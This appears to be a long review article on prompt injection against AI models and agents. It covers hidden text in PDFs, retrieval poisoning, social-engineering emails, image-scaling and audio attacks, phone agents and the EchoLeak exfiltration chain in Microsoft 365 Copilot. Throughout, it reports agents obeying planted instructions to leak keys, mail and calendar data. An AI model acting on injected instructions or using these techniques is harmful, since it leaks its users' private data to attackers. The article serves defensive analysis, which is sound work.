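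A developer can't reserve part of a prompt for text that the model will treat only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes comparing the two problems dangerous. He had noticed that many people with experience of securing websites assume they are alike. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so filters, special training and labels on untrusted text all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

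In a post, David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with some authority that can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot fully repair a language model, and advises organisations to limit what a confused one can do. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. David C also warns that language models may follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built on vulnerable code.

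The point about the next token is correct, but it proves only that the design does not guarantee a separation between instructions and data. David C claims in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated" and in another that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix. The weaker claim is better supported, since a model might still learn to keep the two separate very reliably. Even then, the model would offer weaker protection than a parameterised query, because an attacker can send another email whenever one fails.

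The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for everyday use, because people often want an assistant to act on an email, whereas a database never needs to execute what is in the name field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two security groups, nevertheless cites parameterised queries as an example to follow. The paper calls for the software around the model to decide, by fixed rules, when an instruction from outside is safe to follow. David C's advice also favours safeguards that do not depend on the model.

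### Text that the reader cannot see

A person who checks a document before giving it to an assistant may not see all the text the model will receive. A PDF consists largely of drawing instructions that specify each character's position, font and colour. Software that extracts the text usually keeps the characters and discards the rest, so white letters that a person cannot see on a white page reach the model as ordinary text. *PhantomLint* (2025) also lists tiny type, full transparency and pictures laid over text as ways to hide text, and notes that many academic papers have contained prompts in white lettering.

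Other text never appears on the page. HTML, the format of web pages and many emails, allows comments that a browser does not display. PDFs can have annotations, and photographs carry metadata such as when and where they were taken. Whether any of this reaches the model depends on the extraction software.

Metadata can mislead a model without containing an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a photograph with a false but plausible GPS position. An investigator would notice the problem only by comparing the position with the scene in the picture, which isn't part of a routine review. A model can make that comparison, but the deception works if the model resolves the mismatch without mentioning it.

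Extraction also removes the evidence that text was hidden. A filter that receives only the extracted words cannot tell that a sentence was invisible on the page, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and built a detector that examined both the text and the structure of the file. In all 973 test pairs, it rated the file with hidden instructions as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart. Detectors that used only the structure did poorly. One that used only the text got a perfect score, but further checks showed that it relied on accidental clues in the test files. *CrackedPDFs* does not claim that its combined detector would do as well on real documents, which are far more varied than one-page files from fourteen templates.

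Rejecting every file with invisible text would be impractical, because scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. Software could instead give the model an image of the page, which shows roughly what a person would see. This would leave out white text on a white background, but instructions in the image itself could still steer the model.

Attackers have less need to hide their instructions in a zero-click attack, because an employee who never opens the email won't notice a strange sentence in it. Hiding the text mainly helps if someone investigates later, or if the attack depends on a person uploading the document.

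### Getting a planted message retrieved

An instruction has no effect on the model until it enters the context. Many experiments skip this step by placing the malicious text there directly or by having the user ask about the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieval would bring malicious text into the context, using eleven standard document collections and questions people normally ask. Retrieval never selected malicious text that the researchers had simply planted among the genuine documents, because the genuine documents matched the questions better.

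The researchers overcame this barrier by adding a short fragment to the malicious text, tuned to match an expected question. Retrieval then almost always selected that text. The attacker must guess the question and have access to the embedding model, which turns text into points for comparison, but does not need to see the other documents. Companies sell access to many of these models, and tuning a fragment for one question cost as little as 21 cents with OpenAI's. In one test, a single email led a system built on GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in over 80 percent of attempts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so that figure is a poor guide to current models. The retrieval result does not depend on the answering model, because retrieval happens before that model reads anything.

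An assistant that summarises the overnight inbox reads every new message, whatever its subject, so there is no barrier to it reading an attacker's message. The "latest email" tests are quite realistic for this kind of product, though not for an assistant that searches a large archive.

### From crude commands to ordinary business

Filters, and models trained on examples, can now recognise crude commands to ignore earlier instructions fairly easily. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, in which an email about a company restructuring listed routine tasks and claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside service. It worked on ChatGPT in half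 of the tests. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

In 2026, researchers tested email agents with messages that falsely reported a technical fault in the mailbox and presented the attacker's action as the repair. The assistant did not have to abandon the user's task, because the supposed repair appeared to be a step towards completing it. The researchers ran 480 trials, using five emails for each of four goals, such as stealing or deleting messages, on four agent frameworks and six models. The false reports succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials, while four kinds of crude command succeeded in between 4.6 and 8.1 percent.

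The team then tested 63 working email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software. It tried to make each application find and disclose private messages. The team used Gmail accounts to test every application with each of the six models, and the attack eventually worked in all 378 combinations. It took an average of 1.84 attempts, ranging from 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests of GPT-5.2 with ten email services, the average was 1.89. All the mailboxes were test accounts with invented data.

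The perfect score is not comparable with the 73.5 percent because it allowed repeated attempts, while the lower figure counts single attempts. Real attackers can usually try again too. A more important limitation is that the applications came from code-sharing sites, so the results are weak evidence about large commercial products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which may have further protections. Of the 63 applications, 57 could perform mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. The researchers warned the developers of all 63 applications and of the four frameworks. Twenty-two acknowledged the problem, but the flaws had not been fixed when the study was published.

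### Whether the problem can ever go away

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the problem. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, but it can still lead an assistant to pay a fraudster. An assistant that ignores all such claims will refuse genuine refunds.

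Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, using five factors: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same factors to an assistant's actions. An attacker can lie about any of them, for example by forging the sender or inventing a permission. An attacker can also describe all five factors accurately and appeal to the user's interests, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless the assistant replies.

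One study tested whether current filters can detect false claims of permission. It used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter made by Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results show that the two filters do not check for false permission, but a filter trained on such claims might well detect them.

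The false claims of permission also made little difference at first. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8 percent of those that did not. The larger failure was sending replies nobody had requested. The test setup encouraged this, because the assistant's instructions were to send emails without asking first whenever it judged that appropriate.

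The stronger evidence comes from emails that a second AI model revised after each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails worked in under 1 percent of cases, while the revised ones eventually worked in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. The revised emails most often included a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as the user's own words. The attacking model could see the assistant's rules and got detailed feedback, which an outsider would normally lack. But the finished emails also worked without changes in 63.3 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The tests tried to make the assistant send an unrequested reply, which is less serious than leaking a mailbox.

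Assistants were less likely to go beyond what the user had authorized when they had more context. In scenarios without an attacker, the user gave the assistant a limited job and then someone asked it for something beyond that job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9 percent of the time when it had no record of earlier requests and 7.0 percent when it had one. GPT-5.4 complied 36.2 percent of the time without the record and 24.5 percent with it. In another test, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases, but in 12 percent when the user had stated that outside messages needed approval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent it when given the same rule.

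The impossibility argument itself is a short piece of mathematics. Take two situations in which the assistant sees exactly the same thing, such as an email saying that the finance manager has approved a payment. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker made it up. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays. Since it sees the same thing both times, *p* is the same in both situations. The chance of paying the attacker is *p*, the chance of refusing the genuine request is 1 − *p*, and

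*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of at least 50%. An assistant that always pays or always refuses will always be wrong in one of the two situations. A more intelligent model would not do better, because it would still lack the information it needs.

The proof is sound, but it is much narrower than the paper's title. It applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show that they exist in every deployment. If the assistant can check the approval with the finance manager, it no longer sees the same thing in both cases, and the theorem does not apply. The result limits how well a human clerk or a model can judge a message without enough evidence. It does not establish how often such situations arise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as assistants work with less supervision,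 a plausible forecast that is not part of the proof.

Each method of verification covers only some claims, and an attacker can make others. The researchers who tested the 63 applications also built a safeguard that compares claims about the mailbox with the mail server's records, then checks that the proposed action fits the user's task. None of their attacks succeeded against it in 480 trials. But a mail server has no record of whether a manager approved a payment over the phone.

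### Safety with a model that is sometimes fooled

A system can prevent harm even when its model is deceived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, as something that may behave badly for any reason. A separate component called a reference monitor checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. If the model tries to send private files to a stranger and the monitor blocks the attempt, the paper does not count that as a security failure.

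Suppose the furniture maker's policy allows payments only to bank accounts that its finance department has registered. Even if the stranger's email completely convinces the model that a supplier has a new account, the payment fails. This is consistent with the theorem, because the policy sets the probability of paying an unregistered account to zero and allows the opposite error, so a genuine supplier that has changed banks must wait until somebody registers the new account. That trade-off makes sense for payments, where a delay does little harm and a mistake may lose a great deal of money, but not for an assistant whose main job is to answer strangers.

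This protection depends on how well the policy is written. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly exempted one for testing network connections. A researcher showed that an instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to leak passwords and keys. Good policies are also harder to write for assistants than for phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is harder for an assistant because each request gives it a new job, often in vague language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists turning such requests into exact policies as an unsolved problem.

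Developers can keep an attacker from influencing an agent's plan by locking it before the model reads any outside material. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that such plans are brittle, since even a harmless error along the way can leave the agent stuck. Common tests obscure this weakness. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for these attacks, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. But if the plan can change, an attacker can influence it again, so Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge proposed changes only if it sees a short, structured description instead of the raw email.

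They also think some decisions need a person, because even a perfect model could not know which emails a particular user considers urgent, or whether a company would accept the risk of installing an unfamiliar program. OpenAI draws a similar comparison with staff who handle customer complaints. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and some will succeed, so companies use software to limit how much any one employee can pay out.

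## Instructions carried by images, screens and sound

The stranger's email to the furniture maker may contain a voice note or a photograph of an invoice instead of a written demand. Many current models take in pictures and sound directly, so an instruction can reach them without appearing in the message's text, even if the decoder has no flaws.

### From pixels and sound waves to model input

Many products shrink large pictures before the model receives them, because larger pictures take more computation. An image encoder then divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. These lists go into the context alongside the user's request and the developer's rules. The model can read text in the picture without first converting it into characters, because it learned in training to connect such visual patterns with words.

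In older designs, a separate program transcribes speech and the language model receives only the transcript. Newer models process the sound itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. Some models convert sound into audio tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like the tokens for written words. Others receive acoustic features as lists of numbers, and a few combine the two. Processing sound directly is faster and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice, but the system need not produce a transcript that a filter could check.

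A text-only filter might check the subject line, body and attachment's file name but miss a command that the model reads from the attached image or recording. To catch the command, the filter would need another program to extract the text from the image or transcribe the speech first. The extracted text would also have to match what the model reads, which some attacks prevent.

Sound also makes it harder to tell instructions from data. If a user uploads a recorded meeting and asks aloud for a summary, the model receives several people's voices, but only the user is entitled to give it instructions.

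### Lettering and altered pixels

The simplest malicious picture contains plainly readable text, as in a scanned letter or a screenshot of a chat. A product can extract the words with text recognition and pass them to its ordinary filters.

Other pictures contain text that people overlook. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity whose assistant answers questions about screenshots of web pages. They put an instruction on a page in lettering so faint that a person would hardly notice it. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant followed the instruction and misused the browser's tools. They suspect that Comet used text recognition but could not confirm it. If it did, a filter could have checked the extracted words, and Comet passed them to the model without distinguishing them from the user's question.

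The same post describes a simpler failure in another AI browser, Fellou. The user only had to ask it to go to a website, and it sent the page's visible text to the model, where that text could override the request. Browser assistants act with the user's logins, so an instruction on one site can make the assistant act in the user's bank or email account on another. Both attacks depend on the user visiting a malicious page, and the post gives no success rates. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave reported the Fellou problem on 20 August 2025 and the Comet problem on 1 October, and published both on 21 October. The post's timeline lists no reply or fix from either company.

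A picture can also look harmless at full size but show a legible instruction after a product shrinks it, because the software calculates each pixel of the smaller version from several pixels of the original. The user sees the original, while the model receives the smaller version. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that such pictures worked on the website, programming interface and command-line tool (Gemini CLI) of Google's Gemini, on Google's Vertex AI Studio, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had to find out how each system resized pictures, but it did not need the internals of the models.

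In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to Gemini CLI, and the text that emerged from it made the tool send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and nobody had to approve the transfer.

According to AllMind, a site that summarises business news, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user must first turn off safeguards. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which tells Gemini CLI to trust every tool call. Both accounts can be true, since users who accept another company's default settings may weaken Google's without realising it. Google's objection applies to the calendar theft but does not explain why the model received a picture the user never saw. Tecnobits' *Orders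 in a photo* reports that Google called the problem an industry-wide challenge and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

The user uploaded the picture in this demonstration, so it was not a zero-click attack. The attack could work without the upload if an assistant processes pictures from incoming mail and shrinks them in a way the attacker can predict.

Pictures can also steer a model without containing any lettering for text recognition to find. An attacker with access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate small changes to many pixels that together push the model towards a chosen answer. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their altered pictures and recordings made the model write the attacker's instruction in its own reply and then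 follow it later in the conversation.

Chen and colleagues describe that work as a proof of concept on two models, with changes that people could notice. It shows that the method is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of danger to commercial products than the tests with lettering, because few attackers have the parameters of a closed commercial model, and they don't need those parameters to put ordinary words in a picture.

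### What a phone agent reads from the screen

An agent that operates an Android phone can get the contents of the screen from screenshots or from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, labels and text in an app. Screen readers for blind people depend on this tree. Agents use it because it takes less computation to process and is more reliable than screenshots alone, but it can include text that is not visible on the screen.

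In August 2026, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (*Not an A11y*) tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real Android phones. They ran each framework with two models with public parameters, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. The user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of the day's events. The researchers planted an instruction, in material the agent would read during the task, to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the installed software) and include it in the answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did all of this.

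| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the same app | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Accessibility text not visible on screen | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
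| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact's details | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

Notifications and calendar events matter most for zero-click attacks, because a stranger can often create them by sending a message or an invitation. The agent then reads the instruction when the user asks it to review notifications. Text that exists only in the accessibility tree is harder to plant. In the study, it came from an app the researchers had written, so a real attacker would need some control over an app on the victim's phone.

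A ninth test, on MobileRun only, altered a stored guide that the agent uses when planning how to use an app. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials. Including this test raises MobileRun's averages to the study's headline figures of 82.2 percent with Gemma and 54.4 percent with Qwen. But the guide is part of the agent's files, so an outsider who can only send messages would first need a way to change it.

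The study consisted of 420 trials. Each MobileRun figure in the table combines 20 trials across four configurations, while each Mobile-Use figure comes from only five. An attack that works 45 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in twenty sets, so the zeros do not prove safety. The agent can also cause trouble without completing the attack. Mobile-Use with Qwen took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 27.5 percent of trials, nearly twice the rate at which the attack succeeded. The study did not test closed commercial models, and finding a build number is much less harmful than sending money or private messages.

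Giving the agent a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree had mixed effects. With Gemma, it reduced MobileRun's average from 89 to 62 percent when the framework planned before acting, but raised it from 85 to 90 percent when the framework acted directly. A screenshot can show that some text in the tree is invisible to the user, but the agent still has to notice the difference and treat it as suspicious.

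Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that software label each piece of text with the app it came from and whether the user can see it. Text from apps should not change the agent's plan unless the user allows it. If an agent tries to open the settings while summarising a note, the software should check that step against the user's request or ask the user. They also suggest automatically comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot, which might reveal hidden text but would not help against a visible notification. They have not tested any of these remedies on their benchmark.

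### Voice commands before language models

Strangers could control voice assistants long before those assistants used large language models, because early products did not check who was speaking. In June 2014 a television advertisement for Microsoft's Xbox included a voice command that viewers' consoles obeyed. In January 2017 a news presenter repeated a child's request to Amazon's Alexa for a dollhouse, and viewers' devices placed orders too.

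Researchers also found ways to hide commands from human listeners. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of attacks on audio agents, cites early work on disguised voice commands, commands inside songs and lasers aimed at microphones. DolphinAttack used ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Microphones distort sound slightly, and this distortion can turn the ultrasonic signal back into speech inside the device. DolphinAttack needed special equipment, but a later attack called NUIT worked with ordinary loudspeakers.

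These attacks mostly delivered short commands to programs with limited functions. An assistant built on a language model can follow longer instructions and use several tools, so hidden speech can now do more damage.

### Speech that people hear, misunderstand or miss

The attacker's speech can be audible if the user does not understand it or pay attention to it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sound that plays while the user is talking to an assistant. Some of its ten methods left the speech audible but made it very fast or used a dialect or foreign language. Others made it resemble background noise or moved it beyond the range of human hearing.

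Researchers generated 2,160 attack recordings and tested 11 agents with simulated tools for tasks such as payments and smart-home control. On average, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction in 69.1 percent of cases. The attacks did not require access to any model's internals. Because the tools were simulated, the figure measures what the model tried to do, and a finished product might have blocked some of those actions.

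Liu and colleagues also played attacks through the air at various distances and angles, and tried selected ones on the commercial Doubao AI Smartphone with human volunteers. Some attacks still worked, and the volunteers found some instructions hard to notice or understand. The researchers present these results as evidence about particular cases, not as a general success rate for phones.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, attacked models that accept speech, including commercial ones, by playing sound near the upper limit of human hearing through ordinary loudspeakers. They had no access to the internals of these models, but used those of a separate model to prepare the wording. In a listening test, people could not tell whether the background sound contained the attack.

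That study tested attacks meant to get models past their trained refusals, not to steal data or misuse tools. The highest scores on commercial models were 0.94 for avoiding a refusal and 0.925 for obtaining a specific and convincing answer. These scores show that a long spoken instruction can reach a model without people nearby hearing it, but they do not measure how often an assistant would forward private email.

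The attacker must get a loudspeaker near the victim's device to play the sound, perhaps by hiding the sound in a video that someone watches. The same sound would probably fail as an email attachment if the assistant decodes the file directly, because the method depends on distortion in a microphone. A sender with no access to the room must use speech in the file itself or computed changes to the audio.

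### Computed changes to a recording

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) compares added speech with computationally altered speech in one example on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. The user asked how many stars are in the solar system, and the researchers added a hostile spoken instruction. The model ignored the instruction and correctly answered that there is one. After the researchers used computation to alter the added sound, the model gave the attacker's answer instead. A single example can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model that resists ordinary speech may still be vulnerable to altered speech.

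Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds so that a model would do what the attacker wanted, no matter what the user asked about the recording. They first ran 13,000 trials on 13 models, each with a user request they had not used when preparing the recording. The attacks made the models refuse harmless requests, give false information or send malicious links, among other things. They also tested three models with tools, trying to make them search the web, download files and email the user's calendar entries to an attacker.

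Average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96 percent. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to attack, with rates between 15 and 42 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer ways to make fine changes. The attack that sent the calendar by email succeeded 59 percent of the time on Voxtral-Mini, because the model often checked with the user before sending.

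The attack worked less often on longer recordings. With 15 seconds altered, the success rate against the smallest model fell from 97 percent for a one-minute clip to 58 percent for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 percent. The attack in this test was meant only to make the model act as if it could not hear the audio, so the rates might differ for tool misuse.

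An attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, but companies publish some of the models behind their commercial services. Chen and colleagues prepared recordings on public models and sent them to voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral through the companies' programming interfaces. The recordings made the Azure agent misuse its tools 58 percent of the time and a small Mistral agent 65 percent of the time. The rate was 41 percent for a larger Mistral agent with the same audio encoder but a different language model. The researchers informed both companies.

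Those tests included deployed services but not complete consumer products such as phones or smart speakers, and Chen and colleagues supplied the recordings as files. They argue that an attacker could deliver such a recording through an online meeting or a message that an agent processes automatically. Either route would fit a zero-click attack, but they did not test either one.

Their claim that the changes are imperceptible also needs some caution. The method disguises the changes as natural room echo, and the team judged the result with standard measures of sound quality, not with human listeners. The reference recording already had an echo added, so the scores do not count the echo itself as a change. A listener who knows the original might notice the difference, but a first-time listener would have little reason to suspect it.

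### Defences for pictures and sound

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking large pictures. If a product has to change a picture, it should show the user the exact version that the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large original, so users couldn't see the text that the attack depended on. A preview would have exposed that text to an attentive user, but previews can't expose computed pixel changes and don't help when an assistant processes a picture in the background.

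Software can check background items automatically by extracting text from pictures and transcribing sound. It has to scan the version sent to the model, after any resizing, or it will miss the same text that the user misses. There is still the usual difficulty of telling malicious sentences from harmless ones. Computed changes largely escape this check because the altered recording need not contain the attacker's words. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, those words first appear in the model's output.

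Chen and colleagues tried several other defences. Warning the model about injections and giving it examples lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to compare its answer with the user's request caught 28 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless recordings. Distorting the sound and checking whether the model's output changed detected attacks little better than guessing.

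A better detector examined attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input affects the model's next token. The altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request. The detector caught 93 percent of them, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers designed recordings to disturb attention less, detection fell to 69 percent, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector requires access to the model's internals, which in practice only the provider has for closed products.

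Speaker verification checks whether a command comes from the owner's voice. It would have helped against the dollhouse broadcast, but Liu and colleagues identify several obstacles. Many devices serve visitors or several members of a household, so the product may not have a sample of every legitimate voice. An attacker can also imitate a voice, and checking each command takes time. Their own defence separates overlapping sounds and tests whether the speech is consistent with a single speaker, which requires no stored samples. It detected attacks with up to 96 percent accuracy, but gave more false alarms where many people were talking.

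Identifying the speaker is less useful for voice notes, because a stranger's recording is expected to contain a stranger's voice and the user may want a summary of it. It makes more sense to let the recording supply information but not authorise actions. Trail of Bits proposes the same for images, with explicit user confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive tool call. This rule is fairly easy to apply to attachments because the product can identify which files came from outside. Live sound is harder because the user's commands and the attacker's speech may enter through the same microphone.

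Confirmation also fails if the user does not hear the whole question. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) covers an attack that the security firm SafeBreach demonstrated on Gemini through Android notifications. Gemini's voice assistant did not read the text of links aloud (IT之家, *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞*, 2026), so an attacker could put the real question in a link. The user's spoken "yes" to something harmless would then count as permission for a different action, such as operating smart-home devices. SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google improved its content classifier that November. Reading the entire request aloud would give the user a chance to refuse even if the classifier failed to recognise a malicious notification.

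## How one email could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that the text of one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to a stranger. The method, called EchoLeak, needed no altered pictures or recordings and did not rely on tricking anyone into approving anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and knows of no attack that used it.

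### What Copilot could read, and what protected it

Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so it can draw on the emails and files the employee can open. Its context also held the whole conversation so far and some details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could leak any of this.

Any outsider could send the email. The victim then had to use Copilot at some point but did not have to open the email, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents.

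Copilot had four safeguards against this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming material for injected instructions before the model received it. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The page that displayed the answers used a content security policy, which limited the sites from which the browser could load pictures. Copilot also normally named the sources of an answer, so a user might have noticed a strange email among them. None of these safeguards controlled which documents could appear together in the model's context.

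### How each boundary failed

The classifier depended on injected instructions looking different from ordinary business mail. Ravia's team wrote its instructions as a request to the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia says such emails are very hard, though not impossible, to detect, partly because realistic examples for training classifiers are scarce.

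Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Its permission system checks whether the employee may read an item, and employees may read any mail they receive, so a stranger's email could enter the context alongside internal documents. Copilot retrieved the team's first version when the user asked about earnings reports, according to Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*. A longer version covered many common workplace subjects, so that different passages matched different questions. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

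Once the email was in the model's context, instructions in the email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that context, so the attacker didn't need to know in advance what information the company had.

The attacker used a web address to get the information out. An address can include extra text, and a web server can record every address that a browser requests from it. If Copilot writes a secret into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the secret as soon as anything requests that address. Copilot's link filter was meant to prevent this. However, Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, has more than one way to write a link. The filter had to recognise every form that the display turned into a working link, but it recognised the usual one and missed a less common one.

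At this stage the attack still needed the user to click a link. Using an image instead removed that requirement, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page. A Markdown image has an address, as a link does, and the filter had the same gap for both. The address does not have to contain an image, since the request alone delivers the data. The user would see at most a broken image.

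The content security policy then blocked the request, because the attacker's server was not on the list of permitted sites. That list had more than two dozen entries, some of which covered every site under a Microsoft domain. It protected the user only if the permitted sites did not forward requests elsewhere. Ravia's team first found a way to relay the request through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company sites and shared documents, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to a site run by the attacker. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's service passed the request to the attacker's server.

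Having Copilot name its sources did not help either, because the attacker was already influencing the model that named them. The email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it as a source.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier that failed here was probabilistic, while the link filter and the list of permitted sites were fixed rules. Those rules failed because they were incomplete, and an attacker who found a gap could use it every time.

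### From report to repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, according to Lutra Security. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim Labs published its research on 11 June.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer without anyone having to install it. But to Ravia's knowledge, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack during the roughly four months between the report and the fix.

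Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced on exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked, but the company was fairly well placed to do so because the leaked data would have passed through its own Teams service.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US vulnerability database gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5, while Microsoft gives it 9.3. Microsoft rated the flaw as affecting more than the vulnerable component and as allowing some data to be altered. Without those two judgements, the CVSS formula gives 7.5. Microsoft and the database both rated the attack as needing no user interaction.

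### How much of it was new

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Elsewhere in the same report he makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, limited to major AI applications and to attacks that depend on no specific user behaviour and cause concrete harm. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, in which an email made it search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. Researchers disclosed the attack to Microsoft after it was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. The user had to click the link, so the case does not contradict Ravia's narrower claim.

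The 2024 attack does undermine Reddy and Gujral's broader claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production use. They describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. But EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration, so it qualifies only if demonstrations count, and in that case the 2024 attack came first.

Using pictures to leak data was not new. Zenity Labs credits the technique to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had found it more than two years earlier, and says researchers had known EchoLeak's techniques for 12 to 24 months. Zenity has an interest in this argument because its own work on Copilot is among the precedents it lists, but it still credits EchoLeak with the first demonstrated bypass of Copilot's picture filter. Neither Zenity nor Willison, who also doubted the attack's novelty, names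 an earlier case in which an unopened email made Copilot leak data without a click, so it is reasonable to call EchoLeak the first attack of that kind.

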